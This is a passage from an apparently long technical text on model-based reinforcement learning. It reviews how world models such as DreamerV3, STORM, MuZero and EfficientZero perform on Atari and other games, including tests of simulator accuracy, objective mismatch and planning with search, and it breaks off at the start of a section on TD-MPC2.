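Lu and colleagues repeated this test on all 26 Atari 100k games with every agent except DIAMOND, which would have needed about 17 days of computing per game. The new policy did worse than the original agent in 23 games for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. STORM's new policy scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random button presses earn about 10,800 points.

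Simulus's model was the most useful on its own. Its new policy kept most of the original score in Breakout (138 against 162) and almost all of it in Freeway (30.8 against 31.6), and beat the original agent in Demon Attack, Hero and Krull. In Kangaroo, the score fell from 8,220 to zero. So the same program's frozen models can be decent simulators of some games and useless for others.

The test is demanding because a new policy starts by acting at random and changes greatly as it learns, so it takes the model into many situations that a policy near the end of training avoids. Lu and colleagues trained each agent only once per game, so any single row of their results could reflect an unlucky run, but the pattern across four agents and 26 games is harder to attribute to chance.

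### How a bad simulator can train a good player

Lu and colleagues suggest that these agents don't need a reliable model. During normal training, each rollout is short and starts from a state from real play, and new real play keeps correcting the model. The model then acts as a "local data augmentor" that produces extra examples close to what the agent is already doing. That makes the method closer to model-free learning from stored experience, which would fit the near tie on Atari 100k.

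If this is right, an agent should get worse when its model stops learning, and stopping earlier should hurt performance more. Lu and colleagues froze each model at 0.5T, 0.75T, or T, where T is the normal length of training. In every run, the policy kept playing the real game and practising in the model until 1.5T.

| Agent | Frozen at 0.5T | Frozen at 0.75T | Frozen at T | Never frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
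| DreamerV3 | −19.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.0 |
| DIAMOND | 16.2 | 14.5 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| TWISTER | 19.2 | 7.4 | 8.8 | 21.0 |
| Simulus | 20.5 | 18.2 | 18.9 | 14.8 |
| STORM | −7.2 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 20.4 |

The results only partly support the idea. DreamerV3 collapsed whenever its world model was frozen. DIAMOND and TWISTER also got worse, but freezing the model late hurt them more than freezing it halfway. STORM's final scores follow the predicted order, although Lu and colleagues describe its behaviour as non-monotonic. Simulus did better with a frozen model than with one that kept learning. Its unfrozen score fell from 20.8 at the normal end of training to 14.8 in this longer run, so differences of several points may be noise.

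In the earlier test, the agent still reached 20.5 with its world model frozen halfway through training, but in the Simulus test, a new policy trained entirely inside the finished model reached only −11.6. Maintaining a good policy takes a much less accurate model than training one from scratch. By the time the earlier agent's model was frozen, its policy had already learned a good deal, and the agent kept collecting real gameplay from which new rollouts could start.

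### Finding the steps that spoil a prediction

Lu and colleagues' tests show that the models fail, but not where in a rollout the failures occur. *Events, Not Pixels* (Liu and Tang, 2026) introduces a method for locating them. It replaces some of the imagined frames with real ones and measures how much closer the predicted return gets to the true return. Liu and Tang studied DIAMOND, Simulus and IRIS, an earlier agent that also predicts tokens, along with some models they trained themselves.

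1. They start from a real moment in a game and a fixed list of 60 actions. The emulator plays the actions to produce the real future, and the world model predicts 60 frames for the same actions.
2. A separate network, the detector, looks at each pair of neighbouring frames and the action between them. It reports whether the player gained or lost points and whether the game ended. Each game has one detector, which all the world models share, and its reward reading must pass an accuracy check on separate data.
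3. Adding up the detected rewards, with a discount of 0.99 per step, gives the imagined return. The emulator gives the real one.
4. They replace some imagined pairs of frames with the real pairs from the same steps, run the detector again, and recalculate the return.

They measured the benefit of a replacement as the share of the error that it removed:

$$R = 1 - \frac{\text{average } |\hat{G}_{\text{patched}} - G|}{\text{average } |\hat{G} - G|}$$

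G is the real return and Ĝ is the imagined one. The patched version includes the real frames. An *event patch* replaces the steps where a real reward or the end of a game occurs, plus one step on either side. As a control, a random patch replaces the same number of randomly chosen steps.

Suppose the player wins a Pong point at step 40 and nothing else happens. The real return is 0.99³⁹, or about 0.68. If the ball is missing from the model's frames, the detector registers no point and the imagined return is zero. Replacing the model's frames with real ones at steps 39 to 41 restores the return to 0.68, but replacing three frames from steps when no point is being scored changes nothing.

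Across 44 model-game pairs that passed the reliability checks, covering 16 games, the event patch removed a median of 70% of the return error, compared with 17% for the random patch. It did better than the random patch in 39 of the 44 pairs. For DIAMOND in Freeway, replacing an average of 2.8 of the 60 steps with real frames removed 69% of the error, while replacing all 60 removed 86%. Those few steps therefore accounted for about 80% of the error that real frames could remove.

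The models drew these steps around events slightly better than other steps, with a median pixel error 0.85 times as large. When Liu and Tang replaced the steps with the largest pixel error, the return error fell by only 15%, less than with random replacement. Choosing steps by either of two measures of how similar pictures look worked no better.

Part of this result follows from the method. A return consists only of rewards, cut off when the game ends, so any error in it must come from rewards that the model missed or false rewards that it predicted. Replacing the event steps fixes the missed ones. The method did not guarantee that missed rewards would be the main problem, but they were in 33 of the 44 combinations. False rewards at other steps dominated in five, including DIAMOND in Boxing, where the average imagined return was 6.67 and the real one was 2.31. With DIAMOND's own reward predictor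 in place of the detector, though, the errors in Boxing were mainly at real events.

The choice of detector did not matter much elsewhere. Liu and Tang repeated the analysis with the models' built-in reward predictors, and the event patch still came out ahead in all 25 combinations where those predictors were reliable on real frames. It also came out ahead in Pong and Freeway with the score display hidden, so the detector was not simply relying on the displayed score.

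### Missing events and a repair

A model might draw an event a few steps early or late, or not at all. To tell these apart, Liu and Tang counted how many real rewards the detector found in frames generated by their own networks, which learn to minimise squared pixel error. In Freeway, the detector found 9% of rewards at the exact step and 15% within eight steps. Across five games, the eight-step window recovered less than a quarter of the events missed at the exact step, so most of them were absent from the frames.

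They then trained a diffusion model on the same data. Before seeing most of the results, they predicted that it would clearly reduce the return error if the first network had drawn fewer than half of the events, but not otherwise. This held in all four tests. In Freeway, which they had used to develop the rule, the share of rewards drawn at the right step rose from 9% to 94%, and the average return error fell from 0.60 to 0.15. In Pong, the share rose from 35% to 77%, and the error fell by about half. Breakout and Seaquest also improved, but the diffusion model still missed most of their rewards.

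Liu and Tang conclude that the improvement from diffusion comes from the network, though they don't identify which feature of it matters. They tested whether the gain came from sampling one definite future, since a network trained on squared error tends to blur several together. When they trained the same diffusion network to give a single fixed prediction, it kept most of the gain, and in Freeway it had a lower error than the sampling version. Diffusion also doesn't fully solve the problem, since much of the return error in DIAMOND, itself a diffusion model, still came from missed events.

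The errors affect planning too. Liu and Tang had models rank eight possible action sequences from each of 150 game situations. In the first seven model and game combinations that passed their checks, the event patch improved the ranking every time, while the random patch barely changed it. The median loss from following the model's top choice fell from 0.565 to 0.141, where zero means choosing the best sequence. In Pong, their diffusion model ordered 61% of pairs of sequences correctly, while the squared-error network ordered 50% correctly, no better than guessing.

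### Objective mismatch

These results are an example of *objective mismatch*, the gap between what a model learns to predict well and what an agent needs to predict to make good decisions. Nathan Lambert and colleagues introduced the term in a 2020 paper. A model's training loss usually counts every pixel or token equally, but a decision may depend on only a few of them.

Suppose a Pong screen has 64 by 64 pixels (4,096 in total), with a white ball covering two of them on a black background, and brightness runs from 0 to 1. A model that draws everything perfectly except for the missing ball has a total squared error of 2. A model that draws the ball correctly but makes every pixel 0.03 too bright, which few people would notice, has a total error of about 3.7. Training on squared error therefore favours the model without the ball, although the other is far more useful to a player.

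Objective mismatch is separate from compounding error and can ruin even a single prediction from a real frame. Shorter rollouts reduce compounding error, but they do not help a model that has learned to leave out the ball. Lowering the average pixel error may not help such a model either, because training can lower that error by improving the background.

Mismatch and compounding error often occur together, because once a model leaves out the ball, its later predictions start from a frame without one. Lu and colleagues' frozen-model test cannot separate the two, because a policy that fails it may have been affected by both, and by unfamiliar situations as well. Liu and Tang's results point more directly to mismatch, since the frames that mattered most had a lower pixel error than the others. Their patches do not rule out compounding error, though. If the ball drifts off course at step 12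 and a point goes missing at step 40 as a result, the event patch would still repair the return.

### Making the model attend to small objects

If the training loss undervalues the ball, the obvious remedy is to give the ball more weight. Lu and colleagues call their version Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization. An image-segmentation program, SAM2, marks the ball's pixels in the recorded games, starting from a few frames that a person has labelled. Training then adds a second loss for those pixels alone:

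$$L = L_{\text{image}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{ball}} + L_{\text{other}}, \qquad L_{\text{ball}} = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} (x_p - \hat{x}_p)^2$$

B is the set of pixels that the ball covers, and the ball loss is zero if there are none. x is the real pixel value and x̂ the predicted one. Dividing by |B|, the number of pixels in the ball, makes a small object count as much as a large one. In the 64 by 64 example, leaving out the ball raises the average image error by only 0.0005 but the ball loss by 1. Even with λ = 0.01, the smallest weight that Lu and colleagues tried, leaving out the ball now raises the total loss about 20 times as much as before.

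All five types of model trained on fixed recordings of 100,000 steps of Pong, collected by either the DIAMOND agent or the STORM agent. A new policy then learned only from pictures that the frozen model generated, and played real Pong. The table gives its average score without the ball loss and with the ball loss at the best of three weights.

| World model | DIAMOND's recordings, without | DIAMOND's recordings, with | STORM's recordings, without | STORM's recordings, with |
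|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 | −18.6 | −15.2 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 | −19.7 | −15.1 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 | −21.0 | −17.2 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

The ball loss helped four of the five models on both sets of recordings, but only Simulus produced a policy that could win at Pong, and its win was narrow. STORM did not improve because its main fault was responding poorly to actions, which a better picture of the ball does not correct. The results somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because Lu and colleagues chose each loss weight λ using the same real-game score that they report. The weight matters a great deal. With λ = 1, the DIAMOND and Simulus models trained on DIAMOND's recordings both scored −20.8, worse than with no ball loss.

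Simulus's score depended more on whose recorded play it learned from than on the ball loss. Without the ball loss, it scored −16.8 when it learned from DIAMOND's play and 1.0 when it learned from STORM's. Training data can therefore matter more than how the loss weighs pixels.

Someone also has to decide in advance that the ball is important, and only things that appear on the screen can be labelled, which excludes rules such as "the first side to 21 wins." Peng and colleagues avoid the labelling by having the model predict which parts of the screen are about to change. Training also gives less weight to pixels that stay the same, except when so much changes at once that the game has probably cut to a new scene. Adding this method to Simulus raised its IQM from 91% to 100% and its Breakout score from 153 to 237, but lowered its scores in Chopper Command and Road Runner.

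Kim and colleagues' ITC targets vanishing and duplicated objects without changing how the model is trained. For each token in a new screen, the model either copies one from the previous screen or generates a new one, and it can copy each old token only once. A creature that moves one square to the left therefore cannot appear in two places. In Craftax-classic, a simplified relative of Minecraft, the share of next screens predicted without error rose from 47% to 51%, so even the improved model got almost half of them wrong.

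### OC-STORM and Hollow Knight

Hollow Knight, a 2017 action game with detailed, animated scenery, is a harder test than Pong, where the ball stands out clearly from a plain background. In *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues (2025) trained STORM on the game's boss fights. The pictures its model produced showed the background accurately, but the player and the boss were missing.

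OC-STORM addresses this by giving the world model a separate description of each important object. A person marks the objects in 6 to 12 frames. Cutie, a segmentation network already trained on ordinary video, tracks them through the rest of the play and turns each into a list of 2,048 numbers at every step. The world model predicts how these descriptions and a small image of the whole screen will change. It combines information across objects at each step, so it can represent interactions such as a boss hitting the player, and it also follows each object through time. The policy trains on the model's rollouts, as in STORM.

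On Atari 100k, the mean score rose from 114% for STORM to 135% for OC-STORM, but the median rose only from 42.5% to 43.8%. Almost all the gain in the mean came from the 13 games where the segmentation program could find every object that matters. The mean rose from 148% to 186% in those games and from 81% to 83% in the other 13. Some scores fell, such as Hero's, from 11,434 to 6,441. Adding object information to DreamerV3 in the same way raised its score from 107% to 119%. Giving STORM only the outlines of the objects did not help, perhaps because outlines lose detail at low resolution and are hard to predict.

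Zhang and colleagues did not freeze the model and test it alone, so the gain does not show that OC-STORM is a better simulator. Its policy may instead play better because it receives a clear description of each object. They also describe Atari games as simple enough for STORM and DreamerV3 to model "almost perfectly" from pixels, which is hard to reconcile with Lu and colleagues' findings in Pong.

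In Hollow Knight, Zhang and colleagues gave each agent 100,000 steps, about 3.1 hours of play at nine decisions per second, and did three training runs per boss. STORM learned to fight some bosses well despite the flaws in the images it generated. OC-STORM learned faster and performed better in most fights, with the largest advantage against harder bosses such as Mage Lord and Pure Vessel. Earlier attempts at the game used different bosses, rewards and amounts of play, so STORM is the only close comparison for OC-STORM.

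Cutie has trouble telling identical objects apart, so a fight against several copies of one enemy can confuse the agent. The object descriptions also represent walls and open spaces poorly, which is why OC-STORM still needs the full screen image. That weakness may matter little in a boss fight, which takes place in a closed arena, but much of Hollow Knight involves navigating a large connected map. Zhang and colleagues did not test their agent on that.

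## MuZero: searching a model that does not predict the screen

The ball loss and similar fixes still train the model to predict the screen, but weight its errors differently. DeepMind's MuZero instead uses a model that predicts only rewards, values and likely actions, and searches with it before each decision. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) reports that MuZero matched AlphaZero in Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules, and set a new record on Atari.

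### Three networks and one loss

MuZero's model has three parts:

- The representation function h turns recent play into a latent state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t). In Atari it reads the last 32 frames and the last 32 actions, and outputs a grid of 9,216 numbers.
- The dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action, and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state: rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and returns a policy and a value: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ).

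Only h takes the screen as input. After that, the model moves from one latent state to the next. A latent state does not have to match anything in the game or contain enough information to redraw the screen, so we cannot watch a MuZero rollout as we can a SimPLe rollout.

To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play that starts at time t. It encodes the real screens up to t, then runs g for K = 5 steps with the actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with three targets:

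$$l_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \,\right] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here u is the reward that the game gave, and π is the policy that the search recommended at that moment. The last term discourages large network weights. The value target z adds up the next n real rewards (ten in Atari) and then relies on the search's value estimate ν:

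$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

With γ = 0.997, rewards matter over about 333 decisions, or 22 seconds of Atari play.

The three networks train together, so an error in the value predicted five steps ahead also changes how h encodes the screen. If the latent state omits the ball in Pong, the model mispredicts the lost points and the training loss rises, however few pixels the ball covers, while omitting the background does not raise the loss. But the networks get very little guidance in a game that rarely gives points.

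### One step of the search

MuZero uses a form of MCTS. Each round of the search, or *simulation*, has three stages:

1. Starting from the current situation, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches one that it has not tried.
2. The dynamics function predicts the reward and the next latent state for that action, and the prediction function estimates a policy and a value there.
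3. The search carries the new estimate back along the path and updates the average value of every action on it.

The score of an action a in latent state s is

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+N}, \qquad c = 1.25 + \log\frac{n + 19653}{19652}$$

Q is the average value that earlier simulations found for the action, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N is the number of those simulations, and n is the total for all actions in that state. P, the *policy prior*, is the probability that the policy network gives the action. UCT, the search that Guo and colleagues ran on the Atari emulator, has no policy prior and treats all untried actions alike. In a small search, c is almost exactly 1.25.

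Suppose a Pong player has three choices and the search has already run 16 simulations. The square root is 4, so the second term is 5P/(1+N).

| Action | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.5 | 9 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Stay | 0.3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Down | 0.2 | 2 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The search picks "down", although "up" has the higher average, because it has tried "down" only twice. It looks up the latent state stored for "down" and applies the same rule there. Suppose the rule selects a second action that has not been tried. The model predicts no reward on either step and a value of 0.9 at the end, so the estimate for the path is 0.997² × 0.9, or about 0.895. The average for "down" becomes (2 × 0.55 + 0.895)/3 = 0.665, and its visit count rises to 3. The score for "down" is now about 0.92, so the next simulation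 also starts with "down".

MuZero runs 50 simulations per decision in Atari. If the visits end at 20 for "up", 6 for "stay" and 24 for "down", the agent samples its move in roughly those proportions, favoring the most visited action more strongly late in training. The policy network then trains toward 40%, 12% and 48%. If it had given "down" only 20% before the search, this training raises that probability, and later searches start from the better prior.

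### Value equivalence

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) gives a theoretical reason why a model can leave out the pixels. Planning with values uses the model only to compute the Bellman update, which averages r + γv(s′) over the policy's actions and the possible next states.

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same result for every policy π in Π and every function v in V. They are then interchangeable for planning with those policies and functions, so the agent can use the simpler one.

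Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and v(A) = 0 and v(B) = 1. A model that always predicts a third state C, with v(C) = 0.5, gives the same value update as the true dynamics. It is value equivalent for v even though its prediction of the next state is always wrong. The equivalence can fail for other functions. If a function is 0 at A and B and 1 at C, its expected value at the next state is 0 under the true dynamics but 1 under the model.

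Every policy or function added to the sets can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues show that with m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of free dimensions left in the transition table is at most

$$|S|\,\left(|S||A| - mk\right)$$

In a game with 10 states and 2 actions, the table starts with 180 free numbers. Two policies and five functions leave at most 100 of them free. With ten functions, none are free, so only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues also prove that training a model the usual way, by maximizing the probability of the observed next states, can miss a value-equivalent model that the network can represent.

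*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) notes that later theoretical work connects a simplified version of MuZero's loss to this principle. But the guarantee covers only the chosen policies. MuZero trains on actions its own policies took, and its loss does not require correct predictions for very different actions.

### Atari at 20 billion frames

Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero separately on each of 57 Atari games, although some of its descendants share one network among several games. They compared it mainly with R2D2, a model-free Q-learning agent with memory. They also tested MuZero Reanalyze, a variant meant to learn from less play. It searches again from stored moments with the latest networks and uses the new results as training targets.

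| Agent | Type | Median score | Mean score | Frames per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | model-free | 1,921% | 4,025% | 37.5 billion |
| MuZero | learned model and search | 2,041% | 4,999% | 20 billion |
| LASER | model-free | 431% | not given | 200 million |
| MuZero Reanalyze | learned model and search | 731% | 2,169% | 200 million |

MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the 57 games, though its median score was only about 6% higher. It used 20 billion frames, roughly half as many as R2D2, but that is still more than ten years of continuous play and 50,000 times the Atari 100k limit. MuZero's lead was much larger at 200 million frames, where MuZero Reanalyze scored well above LASER.

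MuZero scored below the reference human in six games:

| Game | Random | Human | R2D2 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 4,753 | 2,061 | 0 |
| Pitfall | −229 | 6,464 | 0 | 0 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,188 | 1,971 | 0.4 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 5,323 | 15,300 |
| Solaris | 1,236 | 12,327 | 3,787 | 57 |
| Skiing | −17,098 | −4,337 | −30,022 | −29,968 |

MuZero's loss may explain why rare rewards are a problem. If the agent has never reached a reward in Montezuma's Revenge, all its reward and value targets are zero, and a model that predicts zero everywhere fits them perfectly. Every branch of the search then looks equally good. More search does not help, because the agent has to reach a reward by chance before it can plan toward one. In Skiing, R2D2 did as badly as MuZero without using a model, so the model is probably not the main cause of MuZero's poor result there.

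### The price of 50 simulations

Each simulation runs the dynamics and prediction networks once. MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame, or 15 times a second, so live play at 50 simulations per action requires 750 simulations a second, or one about every 1.3 milliseconds. A model-free agent runs its network once per action. Over 20 billion frames, MuZero runs about 250 billion simulations per game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained it for 12 hours on each Atari game, using 32 of Google's TPU chips to play and 8 to train on the results. Board games needed 800 simulations per move and 1,000 chips to play.

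The search also needs a manageable number of actions to choose from. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Sampled MuZero, which searches only a sample of the available actions when there are too many to list. DeepMind has tried a version of MuZero in StarCraft II, where there are far too many to list.

### EfficientZero: two hours of play

Ye, Liu and colleagues report in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) that MuZero does poorly when it has little real play to learn from. They built EfficientZero to fix this by changing three parts of MuZero's training.

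The largest problem was that the model had little signal to learn from. Each reward or value is a single number, and the value targets are noisy early in training. EfficientZero therefore adds a *consistency loss*. The dynamics function predicts the next latent state, the representation function encodes the real next screen, and training pulls the prediction toward that encoding. This gives the model hundreds of numbers to match at each step, still without predicting pixels. Treating the encoding of the real screen as a fixed target helps avoid the failure Zhu described, where a network encodes every screen identically.

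EfficientZero also predicts the sum of rewards over several steps instead of each reward separately. In Pong, if the ball is approaching and the paddle stands still, it is easy to predict that the player will lose the point but hard to predict the exact frame. A model that predicts the sum does not need the exact frame.

MuZero trains on stored play from older and usually worse policies. Its value target adds up several recorded rewards, so it partly reflects how those policies behaved. EfficientZero's remaining change is to use its learned model to correct for this.

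With 100,000 steps per game, EfficientZero reached a mean human-normalized score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%, compared with a median of 14.4% for SimPLe. It was the first agent to beat the average human on this benchmark, and it did so in 14 of the 26 games. DQN needed 500 times as much play to reach a median of 96%. Learning a model is no longer the only way to get this sample efficiency, because BBF, a model-free agent, later reached a higher mean.

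The consistency loss departs partly from value equivalence, because it trains the model to learn more about the next state than the value requires. This helps when data is scarce. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extends this line of agents to cover continuous control as well as discrete actions, and *OptionZero* (2025) extends it to plan with learned *options*, which are sequences of actions that the search can treat as one.

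### How much the search contributes

Schrittwieser and colleagues first tested search during play, using fully trained agents. In Go, MuZero kept improving as its search time increased to 10 seconds per move, although it had trained with about 0.1 seconds, and it matched AlphaZero's search with the real rules. In Atari, scores rose only slightly with more simulations and levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, which means following the policy network alone.

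Search mattered more during training. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that trained with more simulations improved faster, although six simulations, fewer than the game's eight actions, were enough to learn an effective policy. Schrittwieser and colleagues also kept MuZero's network and amount of training but replaced its search-based learning with Q-learning. This version matched R2D2's final score in Ms. Pac-Man but ended far below MuZero. This comparison isolates the effect of search-based learning better than the one between MuZero and R2D2, but it covers only one game.

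Hamrick and colleagues separated the uses of search more carefully in eight tasks, including two Atari games, a small version of Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and simulated robots. They switched off parts of the search and scored the agents on a scale where a randomly initialised policy was 0% and full MuZero was 100%. Without the full search, the agent looked only one step ahead to compute its training targets and chose actions with its policy network.

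| Search for training targets | Search to choose actions in training | Search to choose actions in testing | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 46.7% |
| yes | no | no | 68.5% |
| no | yes | no | 66.7% |
| yes | yes | no | 90.3% |
| yes | yes | yes | 100% |

Search helps by giving the policy better moves to copy and by leading the agent into more useful situations. After training, search added about ten points, and only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly.

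The searches did not need to be deep, either, as trees two steps deep gave reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. Increasing the number of simulations to 625 at test time lowered the median score by 4.7 points. Replacing the learned model with the real simulator raised it by only about 2 points in most cases. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also revealed the hidden timing of the ghosts.

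Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021), in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, found a larger benefit from search during play. Their MuZero Unplugged learns only from recordings, in this case 200 million frames of DQN play for each of 46 Atari games, and never plays the game during training. They trained one policy to copy the recorded actions and another to copy the results of searches run on the recorded situations. They then tried several ways of choosing actions:

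| How the agent chooses an action | Policy copies recorded actions | Policy copies search results |
|---|---|---|
| samples from the policy network | 54.0% | 203.2% |
| takes the highest value one step ahead | 159.2% | 239.9% |
| tree search | 169.7% | 265.3% |

Search during training raised the policy's median normalized score from 54.0% to 203.2%, and search during play raised it to 265.3%. Looking only one step ahead reached 239.9%, so the deeper tree added the last 25 points. Some of the gain over the policy network may come from choosing the best action instead of sampling one. Search may have helped more here than in Hamrick and colleagues' tests because the agent learned from recordings and could not discover and correct its policy's mistakes by playing.

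Training a model helped even when the agent barely searched with it. An agent with no model, which picked the action with the highest estimated value, scored 92.2%. An otherwise similar agent that trained a five-step model but looked only one step ahead scored 159.2%. Predicting several steps ahead seems to have given the network a better representation of the game, a benefit of world models that requires no rollouts.

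### Where the model is accurate

He and colleagues tested whether MuZero's model is value equivalent in practice. They trained agents on three deterministic games: 30 on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole on a cart, 30 on the spacecraft game Lunar Lander, and 20 on Atari's Breakout. For a given state and sequence of actions, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the game's actual rewards.

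Even for the agent's own policy, the model's error was close to zero over a few steps but grew steadily up to the limit of 10 steps (5 in Breakout). Across all sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole and four actions in the other games, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also gave very inaccurate values for the better policies that the same agents learned later. This limits planning, because a search cannot find a better policy if the model gives that policy the wrong value.

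To see how this affected the search, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior, so that the policy network no longer guided it. They also replaced the value network with random rollouts in the model, so that the results would depend on the model. Search with the learned model then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the real game. With the policy prior restored, planning beat the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though not in Breakout. The prior makes the search faster and keeps it among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

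Lu and colleagues' frozen models of Pong had the same weakness, and dropping the pixels did not remove it.

The value network can also mislead the search. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the prior. Performance collapsed even when the search used the real simulator, so the value network must also have been wrong about unlikely actions. A search that picks the highest estimate tends to pick an action whose value is too high. Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on up to 100 mazes of a small Pac-Man game and tested them on new ones. Search with the learned model helped only slightly, and using more than 125 simulations hurt performance. Even with a perfect simulator, scores stayed well below those of an agent that had trained on the new mazes.

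More data may correct the model only slowly. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) describes a game of H steps in which the player presses left or right each time and only the last press matters. Left gives a reward of 1 and right gives 0. A wrong model predicts the correct reward for every sequence except pressing right every time, for which it predicts 100. MuZero's loss compares only rewards, so the data can expose the mistake only if someone presses right H times in a row. With random play and H = 20, that happens about once in a million games. Requiring the model to predict the game's next state would expose the mistake at once, because the wrong model's states record every past press and the real game's states do not.

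When MuZero plays the game as it learns, it has the protection that van Hasselt and colleagues described, because pursuing a reward that the model wrongly predicts produces data that corrects the model. An agent that learns only from recordings can't correct its model this way. Even so, in 44 of 46 games, MuZero Unplugged matched or beat the DQN policy that produced its recordings.

### Random events

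MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so a given latent state and action always lead to the same next state. Many games are random, and researchers have questioned whether MuZero's loss can handle randomness at all. In Jiang's example, the player makes two decisions. Whatever the player does first, the game moves at random to room A or room C. In A, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0, and in C the rewards are reversed. The player can see which room it is in, so the best policy always gets 1. A wrong model replaces both rooms with a single room B, where either choice gives 0.5.

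Suppose the models are trained on recordings of random play. The loss replays the recorded actions inside the model and compares its rewards with the recorded ones. The true model draws its own room at random, so half the time its room differs from the recorded one and its reward is off by 1. Its average squared error is therefore 1/2. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, so its average squared error is 1/4. Training therefore selects the wrong model, which assigns the best policy a value of 0.5 instead of 1.

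In *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the variance of the model's random predictions. The expected loss includes this variance, so training penalises a model for being as random as the game. In Jiang's example, this accounts for the extra 1/4. They estimate the variance from at least two model samples and subtract it from the loss. This corrects the model but not the value network, because the loss still trains the value of one room on rewards from the other. They recommend training the values separately.

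The argument is weaker against MuZero itself, since its model makes no random predictions. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can give correct values one step ahead even in a random game. After the first move in Jiang's example, MuZero could represent "A or C" as one latent state and correctly value it at 1, because the player will see the room before choosing. But if the search goes one step deeper, going left or right from "A or C" gives an average reward of 0.5, so the search would lower the correct value of 1 toward 0.5.

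*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this error but reports that MuZero did surprisingly well in games with randomness. One reason is again the policy prior, which can steer the search away from branches where the error would lead to a wrong choice. A small amount of randomness also seems to do little harm in Atari. The 2021 tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues included *sticky actions*, where the game ignores the chosen action 25% of the time and repeats the previous one. With sticky actions, MuZero's median score fell from 742% to 693%, and its mean barely changed.

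For games where chance matters more, DeepMind developed Stochastic MuZero. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022) splits each step in two. The action leads to an *afterstate*, such as a backgammon board after a player has moved but before the opponent rolls the dice. A chance event then leads to the next state. The search tree alternates between decision points, where the usual rule picks an action, and chance points, where the search draws an outcome according to its predicted probability. The model is not given the chance events. During training, an extra network encodes what happened next as one of a fixed set of codes, and the model learns to predict the probability of each code.

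In backgammon, the model learned 21 outcomes, the number of distinct rolls of two dice. In Go, which has no dice, it learned a single outcome and played as well as the original MuZero. With a much smaller search, Stochastic MuZero beat GNUbg Grandmaster, a strong backgammon program that searches several million positions per move. It also far outscored MuZero in 2048, a puzzle game in which new tiles appear at random. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) puts Stochastic MuZero's average at about 510,000 points and describes this as comparable to the scores of other learning programs, some of which could use the game's real rules.

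These successes came in games with simple, regular chance events. Random outcomes also use up simulations. With three actions and 21 possible outcomes for each, a single step can end in 63 ways, so a search of 50 simulations cannot visit them all. A search that looks further ahead has to skip most of them, and in a video game the random part may be the behaviour of several enemies at once.

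## Continuous control: why search can hurt when the model is accurate

MuZero's search keeps a score for every action the player could take next, which works when a joystick has only a few positions. Steering, aiming and mouse movement can take any value in a range, so a planner can try only some of them. Researchers mostly study this problem on simulated bodies, such as a dog or a humanoid robot, where an action is a set of numbers that drive the joints. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) tests an agent on bodies that need up to 39 numbers per action. If a planner allowed only three settings for each of the 39 numbers, it would still face about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible actions at every step.

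These tasks also leave out much of what makes video games hard. The agent usually reads joint positions and speeds directly, so it doesn't have to predict images, and it faces no opponent. When search fails here, the planning itself is more likely to be the cause.

### How TD-MPC2 picks an action

TD-MPC2 is a leading agent that plans with MPC. Its model resembles EfficientZero's and predicts latent states, rewards and values instead of pixels. A policy network learns alongside it. For each decision, the agent goes through these steps:

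1. It encodes the current observation as a latent state.
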